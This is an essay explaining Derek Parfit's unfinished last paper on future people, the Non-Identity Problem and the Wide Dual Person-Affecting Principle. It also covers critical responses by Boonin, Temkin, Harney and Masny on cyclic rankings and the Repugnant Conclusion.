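# Derek Parfit's last paper on future people and the Wide Dual Person-Affecting Principle

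## The Non-Identity Problem and Parfit's unfinished paper

In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (2017), Derek Parfit asks how we should compare outcomes when our choices affect who will exist. He proposes the Wide Dual Person-Affecting Principle, which holds that one of two outcomes is in one way better if it gives people a greater sum of benefits, and in another way better if it gives each person a greater benefit. Parfit, a moral philosopher who spent most of his career at All Souls College, Oxford, had worked on the question for decades.

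Parfit sent an unfinished draft of the paper to the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* on 1 January 2017 and died unexpectedly early the next day. The draft had no notes and ended with the word "unfinished". In a cover note, Parfit explained that it still lacked a conclusion and that he hoped to use the reviewers' comments to improve the rest. After the journal accepted it, Jeff McMahan corrected slips, supplied the citations and added a few notes, in close consultation with Larry Temkin. McMahan oversees the posthumous publication of Parfit's manuscripts and had discussed earlier drafts with him, and Parfit discusses Temkin's book *Rethinking the Good* at several points in the paper. *Future People, the Non‐Identity Problem, and Person‐Affecting Principles* appeared online on 27 September 2017. It still has gaps where Parfit had left himself reminders to add material in two places, and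 he promises to come back to one objection but never does.

### Ruth, Sarah and Clare

Parfit sorts choices by how they affect who will exist. In a Same People Case, the same people will exist whichever option we choose. In a Same Number Case, the options lead to different people but the same number of them. In a Different Number Case, the number differs too. Parfit starts with Same Number Cases because Different Number Cases are harder, and because we can seldom predict whether an act will raise or lower the number of future people but can easily predict that it will change who they are.

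The cases of three imagined women show why this matters. Ruth is pregnant, and a disease will kill her child at forty unless she takes a painless treatment that would let the child live to eighty. Refusing would be much worse for that child, so it would clearly be wrong.

Sarah has not conceived yet. Any child of hers would die at forty from the disease, which has no earlier effects, but would very probably have a life well worth living. She and her husband strongly want a child, and there is nobody they could adopt. This is a Different Number Case, and Parfit thinks most of us would say that she does nothing wrong by having the child.

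Clare has an option that Sarah lacks. If she conceives now, her child will die at forty, but if she waits two months, she will have a different child, who will live to eighty. Most people believe that Clare ought to wait, and that it would be worse if she did not.

That belief conflicts with two principles that can look like common sense. On the Strong Narrow Telic Principle, one of two outcomes cannot be worse if it would be worse for no one. On the Strong Narrow Deontic Principle, an act cannot be wrong if it would be worse for no one. Both express the thought that "what is bad must be bad for someone", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* quotes from Parfit. If Clare conceives at once, her child will have a life worth living. Had she waited, this child would never have existed, which would not have been better for the child. So her choice is not worse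 for the child, and we can assume it is not worse for anyone else. The telic principle then implies that the outcome is no worse than the alternative, and the deontic principle implies that Clare does nothing wrong. The Non-Identity Problem is to explain what is wrong with choices like hers.

Waiting would have been better for "her child" if that phrase covers whichever child Clare might have, but no particular child gains from the delay. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compares this to a general who always makes his side the winning side, which he might do by winning battles or by changing sides whenever he is about to lose.

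The deontic principle is attractive, and Parfit had once tried a similar one. In *A Reply to Sterba*, Parfit (1987) recalls using the premise that no act is wrong unless it is bad for someone who ever lives. He used it in a suggested explanation of why we have a duty not to create miserable people but no duty to create happy ones. But he wrote that this explanation made cases like Clare's impossible to solve, so one of its premises had to be rejected.

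The problem gets larger because conception is such a fragile event. In *Reasons and Persons* Parfit claimed that anyone whose parents had not conceived them within about a month of the actual date would never have existed. Policies that change the details of daily life change who meets whom and when they have children, and after three centuries, he supposed, a community might contain nobody who would have been born under either of two rival policies. (How many of us, he asked, would have been born if nobody had invented railways and motor cars?)

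Suppose a large community chooses a cheap energy policy that adds to global warming. Several centuries later, the quality of life is far lower than it would have been, and floods, droughts, heat waves and hurricanes kill many people. If the community had paid for the more expensive policy, these people would never have existed, and different people would have lived much better lives. If the victims' lives are worth living, the cheap policy is not worse for any of them, even those who die in the floods. The two narrow principles therefore imply that the choice did not make things go worse and was not wrong. Parfit takes this to be a decisive reason to reject both principles.

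### Does it matter that the effect is worse for no one?

Rejecting the narrow principles leaves open how much it matters that a bad effect is worse for no one. Parfit wrote in 1984 that this fact might make "all the difference, or some difference, or no difference". People who think it makes all the difference keep the strong narrow principles. Those who think it makes some difference hold what he later called a Two-Tier View, on which there is a moral reason to avoid such effects, but a weaker one than if they were worse for the people concerned. Parfit himself accepts the No Difference View.

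His main argument for it uses an example in which there is money for only one of two medical programmes. The first would test pregnant women for a condition that gives the child they are carrying a certain handicap, and treat it. The second would test women who intend to conceive for another condition, which leads to the same handicap. Doctors cannot treat this second condition, but it always disappears within two months, so they would advise the women to wait before conceiving. Under either programme, 1,000 children a year would be born without the handicap in place of 1,000 born with it. If we cancel the pregnancy tests, doctors could have cured the people who are born with the handicap. If we cancel the tests before conception, just as many people will have the handicap, but they would never have existed if we had kept the tests.

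Parfit judged the programmes equally worthwhile. He stipulated that the people in the first group do not know they could have been cured, so they are no worse off than the people in the second group would have been. He also thought they have no stronger claim to be helped; helping them would merely make them luckier. This may not persuade a defender of the Two-Tier View. The argument compares how well off each group is, and the defender thinks it also matters whether the people in the group have lost anything. Parfit reported knowing some people who rejected his verdict and more who shared it. In 2017 he admitted that he had expected most people to accept the No Difference View, and that they had not yet done so.

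Parfit thought the problem was important whether or not the No Difference View is true. If the view is false, it matters less than we supposed whether our policies have such effects on later generations. If it is true, that counts against many moral theories, which imply or assume that it cannot be true.

### Principle Q and the "bad mistake"

In 1984 Parfit supported the No Difference View with an impersonal principle, one that does not appeal to what is better or worse for particular people. According to this principle, which he called Q, if two outcomes would contain the same number of people, the one whose people have the lower quality of life would be worse. (The first edition has "bad" instead of "worse". The revised wording, in the abridged chapter Parfit (1984), *The Non-Identity Problem*, seems better because we need not think it bad that Clare's short-lived child exists.) Q gives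 the verdict most people want about Clare, and about the energy policies if the numbers are equal. It does not apply when the numbers differ, so Parfit treated it as one consequence of a fuller theory of beneficence that had yet to be found, which he called Theory X.

By 2017 Parfit regarded the appeal to impersonal principles as "a bad mistake", though he had not come to think that Q gives wrong answers. Many people reject principles like Q because they believe that the part of morality concerned with well-being must be about what is good or bad for people. Parfit now thought he could give them an explanation in those terms.

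In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit predicted that Theory X would not be person-affecting, but this prediction assumed that causing people to exist cannot benefit them. At the time, he thought it defensible either to accept or to deny that assumption. In his last paper he denies it, so the prediction loses its basis. He had also considered "wide" person-affecting principles in 1984, but dropped them because they seemed to imply the Repugnant Conclusion that a vast population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller one with excellent lives.

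Parfit also made an intermediate attempt, built around the idea of a "general person". David Heyd argued in *Parfit on the non-identity problem, again* that it failed and that we are left with a stark choice between personal and impersonal views. In his final position, Parfit in effect denies that the choice is so stark.

### Why rights and harms do not explain Clare's wrong

Many philosophers have tried to solve the Non-Identity Problem by appealing to how Clare treats the child she actually has. They point out that an act can wrong someone without being worse for that person on the whole, for example by violating a right, inflicting a particular harm, or treating the person as a mere means. Parfit grants that some of these claims are plausible but denies that they solve the problem.

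Parfit compares two women, Clare and Sarah. Each knowingly conceives a child who will die at forty after a life well worth living. Whatever Clare does to her child, Sarah does to hers, and Sarah's act is not wrong. So if Clare acts wrongly, her treatment of her child cannot explain why. The explanation has to mention the child she could easily have had instead, who would have lived to eighty. That child is merely possible, and Parfit thinks the rival solutions fail because they involve only people who are or will be actual.

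Someone who thinks that Sarah wrongs her child can reject the premise that she doesn't. But Parfit had an older version of the argument that needs only a weaker premise. In *Reasons and Persons* he allowed that people might have a right to a full life, and that creating someone whose right nobody can fulfil might be some objection to a choice like Sarah's. He was doubtful, because the child might well waive the right. He cites a man, born to a fourteen-year-old mother, who wrote angrily to *The Times* after a politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies. The man's early years had been hard, but he was glad to be alive. Still, even if the objection to Sarah's choice has some force, there is a greater objection to the choice of a woman who could have had a healthier child instead. The difference can't come from what each woman does to her actual child, since that is the same in both cases.

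A later proposal by Rahul Kumar is less vulnerable to this objection. As David Boonin (2019) presents it in *Solving the Non-Identity Problem*, the right belongs to "her child" in the general sense, and it is a right to have one's vital interests given proper weight when the mother deliberates. Sarah could respect such a right while Clare violates it, so comparing them no longer settles the matter. Boonin replies that the right has no suitable owner. If "her child" means the particular child the woman ends up with, she did as well by that child as she could. If it means the role of being her child, a role has no interests and cannot have rights. And if the actual child holds a right about how its mother treats the role, that right looks ad hoc.

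### Boonin's acceptance of the conclusion

Boonin agrees with Parfit, then, that the familiar solutions fail. He has his own counterpart to Sarah, a woman called Betty whose every child would be blind, and he uses her against rival accounts much as Parfit uses Sarah. But he concludes that acts like Clare's are not wrong.

In Boonin's central example, Wilma can conceive now and have a blind daughter, Pebbles, or take a pill daily for two months and then have a sighted child, Rocks. She conceives now because it is more convenient. Boonin's argument has five premises. Wilma's choice does not make Pebbles worse off than she would otherwise have been; an act harms someone only if it makes that person worse off; Wilma's choice harms nobody else; an act that harms nobody wrongs nobody; and an act that wrongs nobody is not wrong. So Wilma does nothing wrong. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical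 Reviews of his 2014 book, *The Non-Identity Problem and the Ethics of Future People*, Boonin spends five chapters rebutting attempts to resist the premises, then argues that this "Implausible Conclusion" fits common-sense morality better than it first appears to.

In Parfit's terms, Boonin rejects the telic principle and keeps the deontic one. On his view, Wilma makes things go much worse but does nothing wrong. Parfit describes two ways Boonin deals with the discomfort of this conclusion. Boonin compares the case to aid, where most of us think it would be better to send a fairly small sum to an agency and save a distant child's life, yet not wrong to keep the money. He also argues that every alternative solution is even less plausible. He needs this second argument most for a risky energy policy that gives a wealthy society a slightly higher standard of living but, five hundred years later,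 causes a leak of toxic waste that kills tens of thousands of people. He calls the claim that this policy is permissible the Even More Implausible Conclusion.

Boonin is committed to (E), the claim that in the cases that seem to raise the problem, an act that is worse for no one cannot be wrong. Parfit answers with (F), the claim that it is wrong to make things go much worse if one could instead do something that is worse for nobody, violates nobody's rights and has no other moral flaw. The two claims conflict when someone in Wilma's position could have had the healthy child without any sacrifice, and Parfit finds (F) more plausible.

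Boonin might reply that we can rarely avoid making things go much worse without bearing some burden, and that when there is a burden, the comparison with the aid agency applies again. Parfit responds that how much morality can demand of us is a separate question from whether an act can be wrong though it is worse for no one. To answer the second question, we should look at the clearest case, in which the better act imposes no burden on us, and one such case is enough to refute (E).

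This seems right as a refutation of (E). It is hard to believe that Clare would do nothing wrong if she chose the shorter-lived child on a whim, with nothing at stake for herself. But (F) applies to fewer cases than Parfit suggests. In Boonin's version of Wilma's case, the alternative is slightly worse for her because she would have to take pills. Parfit quotes Boonin as saying that Wilma's act is a little better for her, but then assumes that the alternative would not be worse for her. The safe energy policy would also be somewhat worse for the present generation. Read strictly, then, (F) does not apply to either choice. To condemn these choices, Parfit needs a further premise about how much people must give up to prevent a much worse outcome, and the aid-agency analogy still has some force on that question.

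It is unclear how fairly Parfit describes Boonin's view. According to the editorial notes, Parfit paraphrases Boonin's main claim, and Boonin does not regard the aid-agency case as his main example. Boonin wrote to Parfit to explain this, but Parfit died before he could revise the paper. In *Acts and Outcomes*, Parfit (1996) had already replied to an article in which Boonin, then writing as Boonin-Vail, turned one of Parfit's paradoxes about which populations are better into a paradox about which we ought to choose.

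This time Boonin does not seem to have answered in print. His 2019 essay replies to six other critics, and its bibliography does not include Parfit's paper. But he makes a concession there that bears on (E). He allows that an act might be wrong without wronging anybody if it fails to prevent, with little sacrifice, the destruction of something of great value, such as the human species. He insists that this does not apply to Wilma, who destroys nothing. His disagreement with Parfit then comes down to whether passing up a much better life can be wrong in the way that letting something valuable perish can.

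Boonin gives an example that might seem to help him, in which a rescuer can reach only one of two drowning children and picks the blind child because he is slightly closer. Boonin thinks it isn't wrong to let convenience decide. He may be right, but saving the sighted child would have been worse for the blind one, who would have drowned, so (F) doesn't imply that the rescuer acted wrongly. Clare's case is different because nobody would drown if she waited.

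## Existential benefits and the Wide Principle

Parfit's new explanation of why Clare should wait depends on the claim that we can benefit people by causing them to exist. Many people deny this. On Parfit's account, they argue that an outcome benefits us only if the alternative would have been worse for us, and that never existing could not have been worse for us, because there would have been no "us" for whom it was worse. They conclude that being caused to exist cannot have benefited us.

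Some philosophers reject the premise about non-existence. Jonas Harney (2023), in *The Interpersonal Comparative View of Welfare*, lists Nils Holtug and Melinda Roberts among those who think that existing can be better for someone than never existing, and John Broome among those who deny it. If Holtug and Roberts are right, Clare's case has a simple solution, because the child she could have later would gain more, compared with never existing, than the child she could have now. Parfit does not dispute the premise, but instead denies that benefits are comparative.

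Parfit thinks benefits are intrinsic, meaning that a good life is good for the person living it because of what it is like in itself. He contrasts this with what he calls essentially comparative goodness, such as that of a sports team, which we can't judge without knowing how the team does against others. Having friends is better than having none, but he thinks friendship would be good for us even without that comparison. A whole life can then be good for someone in the same way, even if the alternative was no life at all.

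The claim is easiest to accept about harm. In Case One, Sam will either exist and have fifty years of suffering or never exist. It would clearly be worse if he existed. But we can't easily explain this by saying that never existing would have been better for Sam, because that suggests there would have been a Sam who was spared. We could appeal to an impersonal principle that more suffering makes things worse, but Parfit thinks we don't need one, because we can say that Sam's life would be bad for him and that his non-existence would not have been bad for him. He adds that if Sam already existed and we filled his life with suffering, we would plainly be harming him, and that the suffering would be no less bad for Sam if we brought it about by causing him to exist. Parfit thinks anyone who accepts this about harms has to accept existential benefits too.

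Parfit also compares being caused to exist with being killed. In most cases an act harms us only if it makes us worse off than we would have been, but having ceased to exist is not a way of being badly off. He suggests that killing harms us when and because the rest of our life would have been good for us. This comparison supports his view less than the case of Sam does. Someone who thinks that all harms are comparative can say that killing makes a person's whole life shorter and worse than it would otherwise have been. That compares two lives the same person might have had, and there is no second life to compare when the alternative is never existing. Parfit himself points out that never existing can't be bad for us, though being killed can.

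The term "existential benefit" comes from McMahan's *Causing People to Exist and Saving People's Lives* (2013). McMahan argues that "better for" is essentially comparative but "good for" is not, so existing can be good for someone even if never existing would not have been bad for them. Parfit left the question open in 1984 but later adopted McMahan's view.

### The two weaker principles

Using the idea of existential benefits, Parfit compares two principles, both weaker than the strong narrow ones. On the Weak Narrow Principle, an outcome is in one way worse if it would be worse for people. On the Wide Principle, an outcome is in one way worse if it would be less good for people, because it would benefit them less than the other outcome would have benefited people. The people need not be the same in both outcomes.

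The two principles have the same implications if exactly the same people would exist in either outcome, but they can differ when some people would exist in only one. If Clare conceives now, that is good for her child, but it benefits this child much less than waiting would have benefited a different child. On the Wide Principle, Clare therefore makes things go worse. The Weak Narrow Principle does not imply this, because her choice is worse for nobody.

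"Benefits people less than" and "worse for people" also differ in structure. A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between X and Y and between Y and Z, it also holds between X and Z. "Can lift heavier weights than" is transitive, but "always beats" is not, since one team might always beat a second, which always beats a third, which always beats the first. "Benefits people less than" is transitive because we can assess how good each outcome would be for people separately. "Worse for people" is more like "always beats", at least when different people exist in different outcomes.

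### Tom, Dick and Harry

Parfit uses this difference to argue against both the Weak Narrow Principle and the Two-Tier View, which counts existential benefits but gives them less weight than benefits that make someone better off.

McMahan had offered a reason to think that the Two-Tier View might be true. Suppose we can do one of two things. We could enable a future person, who will exist in any case, to live to eighty rather than sixty. Or we could cause someone who will live to eighty to exist in place of a different person who would live to sixty. McMahan concedes that these can seem equally good. But if we choose to create the longer-lived person, the man who dies at sixty can truly think that he could have had twenty more years and that this would have been worse for nobody. If we help him instead, no one is entitled to such a bitter thought. McMahan takes this as a sign that benefits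 with no comparative side to them may matter less. (A few existential benefits do have one. If we could cause the same person to exist with a life of either eighty or sixty years, the longer life would be better for her than the shorter, and McMahan would not discount that difference.)

Parfit's Case Two has three possible outcomes. He assumes that each extra year of life is an equal benefit and that nothing else about the people involved matters.

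| Outcome | Tom | Dick | Harry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | lives to 60 | lives to 80 | never exists |
| B | lives to 80 | never exists | lives to 60 |
| C | never exists | lives to 60 | lives to 80 |

A is worse than B for Tom, and B is not worse than A for anyone, since Dick does not exist in B. So the Weak Narrow Principle implies that A is worse than B. In the same way, it implies that B is worse than C, because B is worse for Harry, and that C is worse than A, because C is worse for Dick. Each outcome would then be worse than one of the others.

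The Two-Tier View leads to the same cycle. Compared with A, B gives Tom twenty more years, which is a comparative benefit. A gives Dick eighty years of existence, while B gives Harry sixty, so there is a net existential benefit of twenty years in A's favour. If existential benefits count for half as much as comparative ones, B is better than A by twenty to ten. By the same calculation, C is better than B and A is better than C. Any discount on existential benefits has this effect.

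If these rankings were right, a series of changes, each for the better, could leave the world worse than before, and it would be very unclear which of the changes we had reason to make. Parfit thinks we should instead ask how good each outcome would be for people. Each outcome gives one person eighty years and another sixty, so the Wide Principle implies that the outcomes are equally good.

In Case Three the totals differ as well.

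| Outcome | Who exists, and how long they live | Total years |
|---|---|---|
| D | Mary to 70, Kate to 50 | 120 |
| E | Kate to 60, Ruth to 25 | 85 |
| F | Ruth to 30, Jill to 10 | 40 |

D is worse than E for Kate, who loses ten years, and E is worse than F for Ruth, who loses five. Nobody else exists in both outcomes in either pair, so the Weak Narrow Principle favours E over D and F over E. Parfit calls this the opposite of the truth. If we also treat "worse than" as transitive, we get the even stranger result that two people living for a total of 120 years is worse than two other people living for a total of forty.

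In one outcome of Case Four, Tom has fifty years of pain and Harry has one day. In the other, Tom never exists, Dick has one day of pain and Harry has two. Only Harry exists in both outcomes, so on the Weak Narrow Principle his extra day of pain makes the second outcome worse, and Tom's fifty years of pain do not count.

Parfit regards these three cases as decisive, but Cases Three and Four show less than he claims. The Weak Narrow Principle describes only one way in which an outcome can be worse, and D is in one way worse than E, since Kate dies ten years sooner. Someone could accept this and add that D is still better overall because of Mary's seventy years. Parfit moves from "in one way worse" to "worse", which is fair only if his opponent has no other principle. The Two-Tier View can also give the right answer in Case Three. At half weight, the forty-five years by which Mary's life exceeds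 Ruth's count as twenty-two and a half, which is more than the ten that Kate loses.

The cycle is much harder to avoid in Case Two, because everything else is equal there. If comparative losses have even slightly more weight than existential benefits, they decide each pairwise comparison and the cycle returns.

### Outcomes and acts

Parfit reports and tries to answer Larry Temkin's suggestion for avoiding the cycle. On Temkin's view, the ranking depends on which outcomes are possible. If only A and B are possible, A is worse, because it is worse for Tom and better for no one. If C is also possible, all three are equally good, because each is worse for one person than some alternative, and by the same amount.

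Parfit replies that the goodness of outcomes can't vary in this way. It would be better if ten people's lives were saved than if five were, whether or not anyone was able to save them. But he grants that the rightness of acts can depend on what else we could do. Suppose I could save a stranger only at great risk to my own life. It would not be wrong to do nothing. But if I could save both that stranger and a second one by taking the same risk, it would be wrong to take the risk and save only one.

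So Temkin could turn his suggestion into a claim about what we ought to do. If only A and B are available, we ought to choose B, because Tom would have a justified complaint about A and nobody would have one about B. If C is also available, each outcome is worse for someone than one of the others, so the complaints cancel out and there is no one outcome that we ought to choose. Parfit has no objection to this version and thinks Temkin might be happy with it.

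Parfit's argument against the original version is less convincing. Everyone agrees that saving ten lives is better than saving five. But Temkin thinks that much of ethics is comparative in a way this example is not, so he need not accept that what holds here also holds for Tom, Dick and Harry. Still, Parfit has shown that we can do justice to Tom's complaint without letting the value of an outcome change whenever a new option becomes available.

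Parfit makes a larger concession in Case Five. In one outcome, Jack will live to seventy and Jane to eighty. In the other, Jack will live to seventy-one, Jane will never exist, and Sally will live to sixty. Parfit thinks the outcome with Jane is better when considered before any of them exists, because Jane would live twenty years longer than Sally, and this does more good than Jack's extra year. Suppose instead that Jack is seventy and about to die, and that we can either give him the extra year or cause Jane to exist rather than Sally. Many of us would think that we ought to save Jack, which Parfit finds fairly plausible. But the outcome with Jane can't have become worse in the meantime, so if we ought to save Jack, we ought to do so even though it would not make things go best. Many people think the same about saving their own children rather than a larger number of strangers.

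Parfit allows that it might be defensible to give smaller benefits to actual people rather than greater benefits to merely possible people, or to people who exist now rather than to future people. He warns that if each generation does this, the quality of life may keep falling, and we and our successors "might together wreck the Earth".

This concession is hard to reconcile with his No Difference View. If our duties to Jack can outweigh a greater benefit to Jane, then the fact that one choice would be worse for someone and the other would not sometimes affects what we ought to do. Parfit calls such beliefs plausible but does not quite accept them, so it is hard to know how much of the view he would have given up.

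### Is the Wide Principle person-affecting?

When two outcomes contain the same number of people and everyone within each is equally well off, the Wide Principle ranks them just as the impersonal Principle Q did. Parfit restates in person-affecting terms what he had once explained impersonally, and we may wonder how much this changes. Unlike Temkin, he does not add impersonal reasons to person-affecting ones. He also differs from McMahan, who accepts impersonal, narrow and wide reasons together in *The Time Relative Account of Interests* and thinks that the narrow ones are sometimes stronger.

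Harney thinks it changes too little. He makes this objection in *On Parfit's Wide Dual Person-Affecting Principle*, published in the conference proceedings *Utility, Progress, and Technology*, edited by Schefczyk and Schmidt-Petri (2021). He calls a principle person-affecting in a weak sense if its rankings depend on how well or badly off people are, and in a strong sense if they also depend on whether particular people are better or worse off than they might have been. Suppose that Ali has a well-being level of 10 and Bel has 5 in one outcome, while Bel has 10 and Cam has 5 in another. (A life below zero is not worth living.) Parfit's principle implies that these outcomes are equally good. But the first is worse for Bel, and nobody is worse off in the second, since Ali does not exist there.

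Harney objects to the two-part version of the principle, but the objection also applies to the basic Wide Principle. The objection fairly describes what Parfit's principle leaves out, and Parfit left it out deliberately. Harney proposes to put it back by adding the Weak Narrow Principle as a further way in which outcomes can be better or worse. This would not bring back the Non-Identity Problem, because an outcome could still be worse without being worse for anyone. But if we add a third outcome in which Cam has 10 and Ali has 5, we have Case Two again, with the same cycle.

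Another kind of person-affecting account of Clare's choice compares lives without tracking who lives them, as Caspar Hare and Ralf Bader do. Hare says that if a woman in Clare's position conceives now, she makes things worse for "her child", whoever that child turns out to be. Harney objects that such accounts leave out some future people whose existence depends on our choices. They also can't distinguish a loss to one person from a mere difference between two people, so they would not help Bel either.

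In a later paper in *Utilitas*, Harney (2025) avoids the cycle by asking what we have reason to do, a question on which Parfit had allowed that the available alternatives can matter. On Harney's Dual View, both how well off people are and their gains and losses give us moral reasons. A gain or loss counts for or against an outcome when we compare that outcome with any available alternative, not only with the one in which the person would have been worse or better off. In Case Two each outcome involves one loss of twenty years and one gain of twenty years, so the reasons balance.

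This creates a problem that Harney calls the Negative Lives Objection. Suppose, for illustration, that we must create Ali at level 1, Bel at −100, or Bel at −1. If we add the reasons together, Bel's gain of 99 over the worst outcome outweighs the small differences in how good the lives are. Harney finds it absurd that we would then have most reason to create Bel at −1, with a life not worth living, when we could have created Ali with a life worth living.

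Harney considers letting a person's gains and losses weaken, but never outweigh, the reason given by how good that person's life is. On this view, a tiny change in someone's well-being, from just above zero to zero or just below, can make an enormous difference to our reasons. So Harney leans towards counting losses but not gains. He argues that leaving out gains ignores less than it seems to, since whatever Bel gains in one outcome she loses in the other.

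The problem arises when the person who might lose has a good life. Suppose we could create Ali at 1, Ali at 100 or Bel at −1. Ali's loss of 99 then counts so heavily against creating him at 1 that we have less reason to avoid creating Bel, whose life would not be worth living, than to avoid creating Ali at 1. Harney tentatively accepts this, partly because we ought to create Ali at 100 in this case. But he admits that other effects can rule that option out. If creating Ali at 100 also gave someone else a horrible life, we might be required to create Bel, whose life would be bad, rather than Ali at 1, whose life would be good.

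The Wide Principle does not have this implication. It ranks Ali at 1 above Bel at −1 whatever other lives either of them might have had. That seems a good reason to keep losses out of the ranking of outcomes, even if Bel's loss must then matter in some other way. Parfit could say of Bel, as he does of Jack, that we may owe it to her to choose the outcome in which she is better off, even though that outcome is no better.

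Views narrower than Parfit's face a further difficulty over what counts as the same person. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Elliott Thornley uses cases of fission, in which one person divides into two. He targets views on which the moral importance of people's welfare depends on whether they exist now, or would exist whatever we do. Such views typically imply that we are never required to create extra people. Thornley argues that they either face fission versions of the problems that trouble impersonal views, and so lose their apparent advantages, or are not so person-affecting after all. The Wide Principle is less exposed to this dilemma because it gives a benefit the same weight whether or not the recipient would have existed anyway.

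## The Wide Dual Principle and the Repugnant Conclusion

When two outcomes contain different numbers of people, "benefits people more" can mean two things. Parfit illustrates this with Case Seven, in which either Tom and Dick both live to forty, or Tom lives to eighty and Dick never exists. He believes that the outcome with one long life is better, and that most of us would agree. The Two-Tier View would explain this by giving Tom's extra forty years more weight than Dick's forty, but Parfit has rejected that discount. Both outcomes contain eighty years of life, so he needs another explanation. He suggests that when the total benefit is the same, it is in one way better if fewer people share it equally.

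Parfit next considers lives that differ in well-being rather than length. Someone at level 50 has received about fifty times the benefits of someone at level 1, whose life is barely worth living, though he warns that the real differences are much less precise than the numbers. In Case Eight, either one person will exist at level 100 or ten other people will exist at level 10. The totals are again equal, and Parfit again thinks most of us would prefer the outcome with fewer people. He gives no further argument for this.

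Parfit now distinguishes two forms of the Wide Principle. On the Wide Collective Principle, an outcome is in one way better if it gives people a greater total sum of benefits. On the Wide Individual Principle, an outcome is in one way better if it benefits each person more. The Wide Dual Principle combines both claims. We didn't need to separate them in Clare's case, because they always agree when the outcomes contain the same number of people and everyone within each outcome is equally well off.

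### What Parfit had overlooked in 1984

According to the Repugnant Conclusion, however many people have excellent lives, some far larger population would be better, even if everyone in it had a life barely worth living. The Collective Principle seems to imply this, because enough lives at level 1 would give people a greater sum of benefits than a smaller number of excellent lives, just as a vast heap of bottles that each held one drop might contain more milk than a few full ones. Parfit rejected the Collective Principle for this reason in 1984.

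Parfit later thought he had made two mistakes. The first was rejecting a strong argument merely by claiming that its conclusion was implausible, which he thought was unjustified. The second was rejecting the Collective Principle rather than combining it with the Individual Principle.

Parfit also recalls that he considered only the collective form in 1984, which isn't quite right. His book of that year set out both a Wide Total Principle, which is the Collective Principle under another name, and a Wide Average Principle, according to which the best outcome gives people the greatest average benefit. If everyone in an outcome is equally well off, the average benefit is what each person gets. The Wide Average Principle therefore ranks all the cases in this part of the 2017 paper as the Individual Principle does, though the two can differ when people are unequal.

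Parfit had found the average view unacceptable on its own. He imagined one hell in which ten people suffer great agony for fifty years, and another in which ten million people suffer just as badly for fifty years minus a day. The average view favours the second hell. He also wrote that the best theory must give value to both quality and quantity, but he had not combined the two wide principles.

### Benefits to each and benefits to all

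The Wide Dual Principle is only the claim that outcomes can be better in two ways, by giving greater benefits to all people together or greater benefits to each person. Where these conflict, Parfit suggests that much greater benefits of one kind would outweigh slightly greater benefits of the other. This does not settle Case Nine, in which either N people will exist at level 100 or 2N people will exist at level 75. Each person in the smaller population has a third more, but the larger population has 50% more in total. Parfit says we may find it harder to decide which is better, and he leaves the case open.

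He is more confident about Case Ten.

| Outcome | People | Level of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | one million | 1,000 | one billion |
| Z | one hundred billion | 1 | one hundred billion |

Together, people benefit a hundred times more in Z than in A, but each person benefits a thousand times more in A. Parfit thinks that both kinds of benefit matter, but that we can plausibly believe the benefit to each person does much more to make the outcome better, so that A is better than Z.

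He supports this by reversing the Repugnant Conclusion. According to his Analogous Conclusion, a much smaller population would be better than many people whose lives are barely worth living, if its members had some much higher quality of life. Few of us would find that repugnant. In Case Eleven, he applies this conclusion to the numbers from Case Ten, starting with the hundred billion people and asking whether the million would be better.

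The comparison helps less than it may seem to, because the Analogous Conclusion is compatible with the Repugnant Conclusion, and the total view implies both, provided that lives can be good enough. For example, a million people at level 200,000 would have more total well-being than a hundred billion at level 1. The total view conflicts with Parfit's view only in Case Eleven, where the better outcome is supposed to have the smaller total, and there he relies on the same judgement as in Case Ten.

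Parfit says the Wide Dual Principle does not imply the Repugnant Conclusion, but he doesn't claim to have escaped that conclusion. In his last paragraph he grants that the belief that a greater sum of benefits is always in one way better might be "one premise of more complicated and forceful arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion". He adds that we might also believe that no increase in the sum of benefits could outweigh great losses in people's quality of life, if the benefits came in much worse lives.

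### Masny's ten trillion people

Masny (2019), in *On Parfit's Wide Dual Person-Affecting Principle*, argues that no complicated argument is needed. He first asks what "much greater" and "slightly greater" could mean. Subtraction gives the wrong result in Case Ten. Each person in A is 999 levels higher, but Z's total is 99 billion greater, so A would not have the larger advantage. Ratios fit Parfit's remarks better, because A is a thousand times better individually and Z is only a hundred times better collectively.

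Masny compares the two ratios with each other instead of counting any ratio above some fixed number as "much". Parfit treats Z's hundredfold advantage as the slighter one, so a fixed number would have to be over a hundred, and real lives seldom differ by that much. Since 1,000 is ten times 100, Masny takes Parfit to be committed to a tenfold condition, on which an outcome is better overall if the ratio by which it is individually better is at least ten times the ratio by which the other is collectively better. Parfit's remark about slight and great benefits applies in both directions, so Masny adds that an outcome is also better overall if its collective ratio is at least ten times the other's individual ratio.

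Suppose Z contains ten trillion people at level 1. Their total is 10,000 times A's, while each person in A is still only 1,000 times better off. By the mirrored condition, Z is better than A, which is the Repugnant Conclusion.

Masny finds it unclear whether Parfit foresaw this. There is some evidence that he should have. In 1984 he described a view on which quality and quantity both always have value, and pointed out that, like the total view, it implies the Repugnant Conclusion, though Z's population must be larger than on the total view.

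Masny considers three repairs. The first is to say that the outcome with greater individual goodness is always better. But then one person at level 80 would be better than a million at 79, and a million people at −79 would be better than one at −80, which repeats the problem of Parfit's two hells. This repair also contradicts Parfit's claim that much greater benefits to all can outweigh slightly greater benefits to each.

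Another repair is to require a ratio a hundred times greater, rather than ten times, before collective goodness prevails. This only raises the number of people at level 1 that Z must contain, here to a hundred trillion. Any other finite multiple would have the same effect.

The most promising repair sets a limit on how much worse the lives can be. Perhaps a greater total can outweigh a loss to each person only if the lives in one outcome are at most ten times better than those in the other. Lives at level 1 could then never outweigh lives at level 1,000. Masny shows that this breaks transitivity:

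| Outcome | People | Level of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | one thousand | 100 | 100,000 |
| B | one million | 10 | ten million |
| C | one billion | 1 | one billion |

B is a hundred times better than A collectively and A is ten times better than B individually, so B satisfies the mirrored condition and stays within the limit. B is therefore better than A, and by the same calculation C is better than B. If "better than" is transitive, C is better than A. But lives in A are a hundred times better than lives in C, so under the limit A is better than C. Parfit can't accept this, because he relied heavily on transitivity in arguing against the Weak Narrow Principle and the Two-Tier View.

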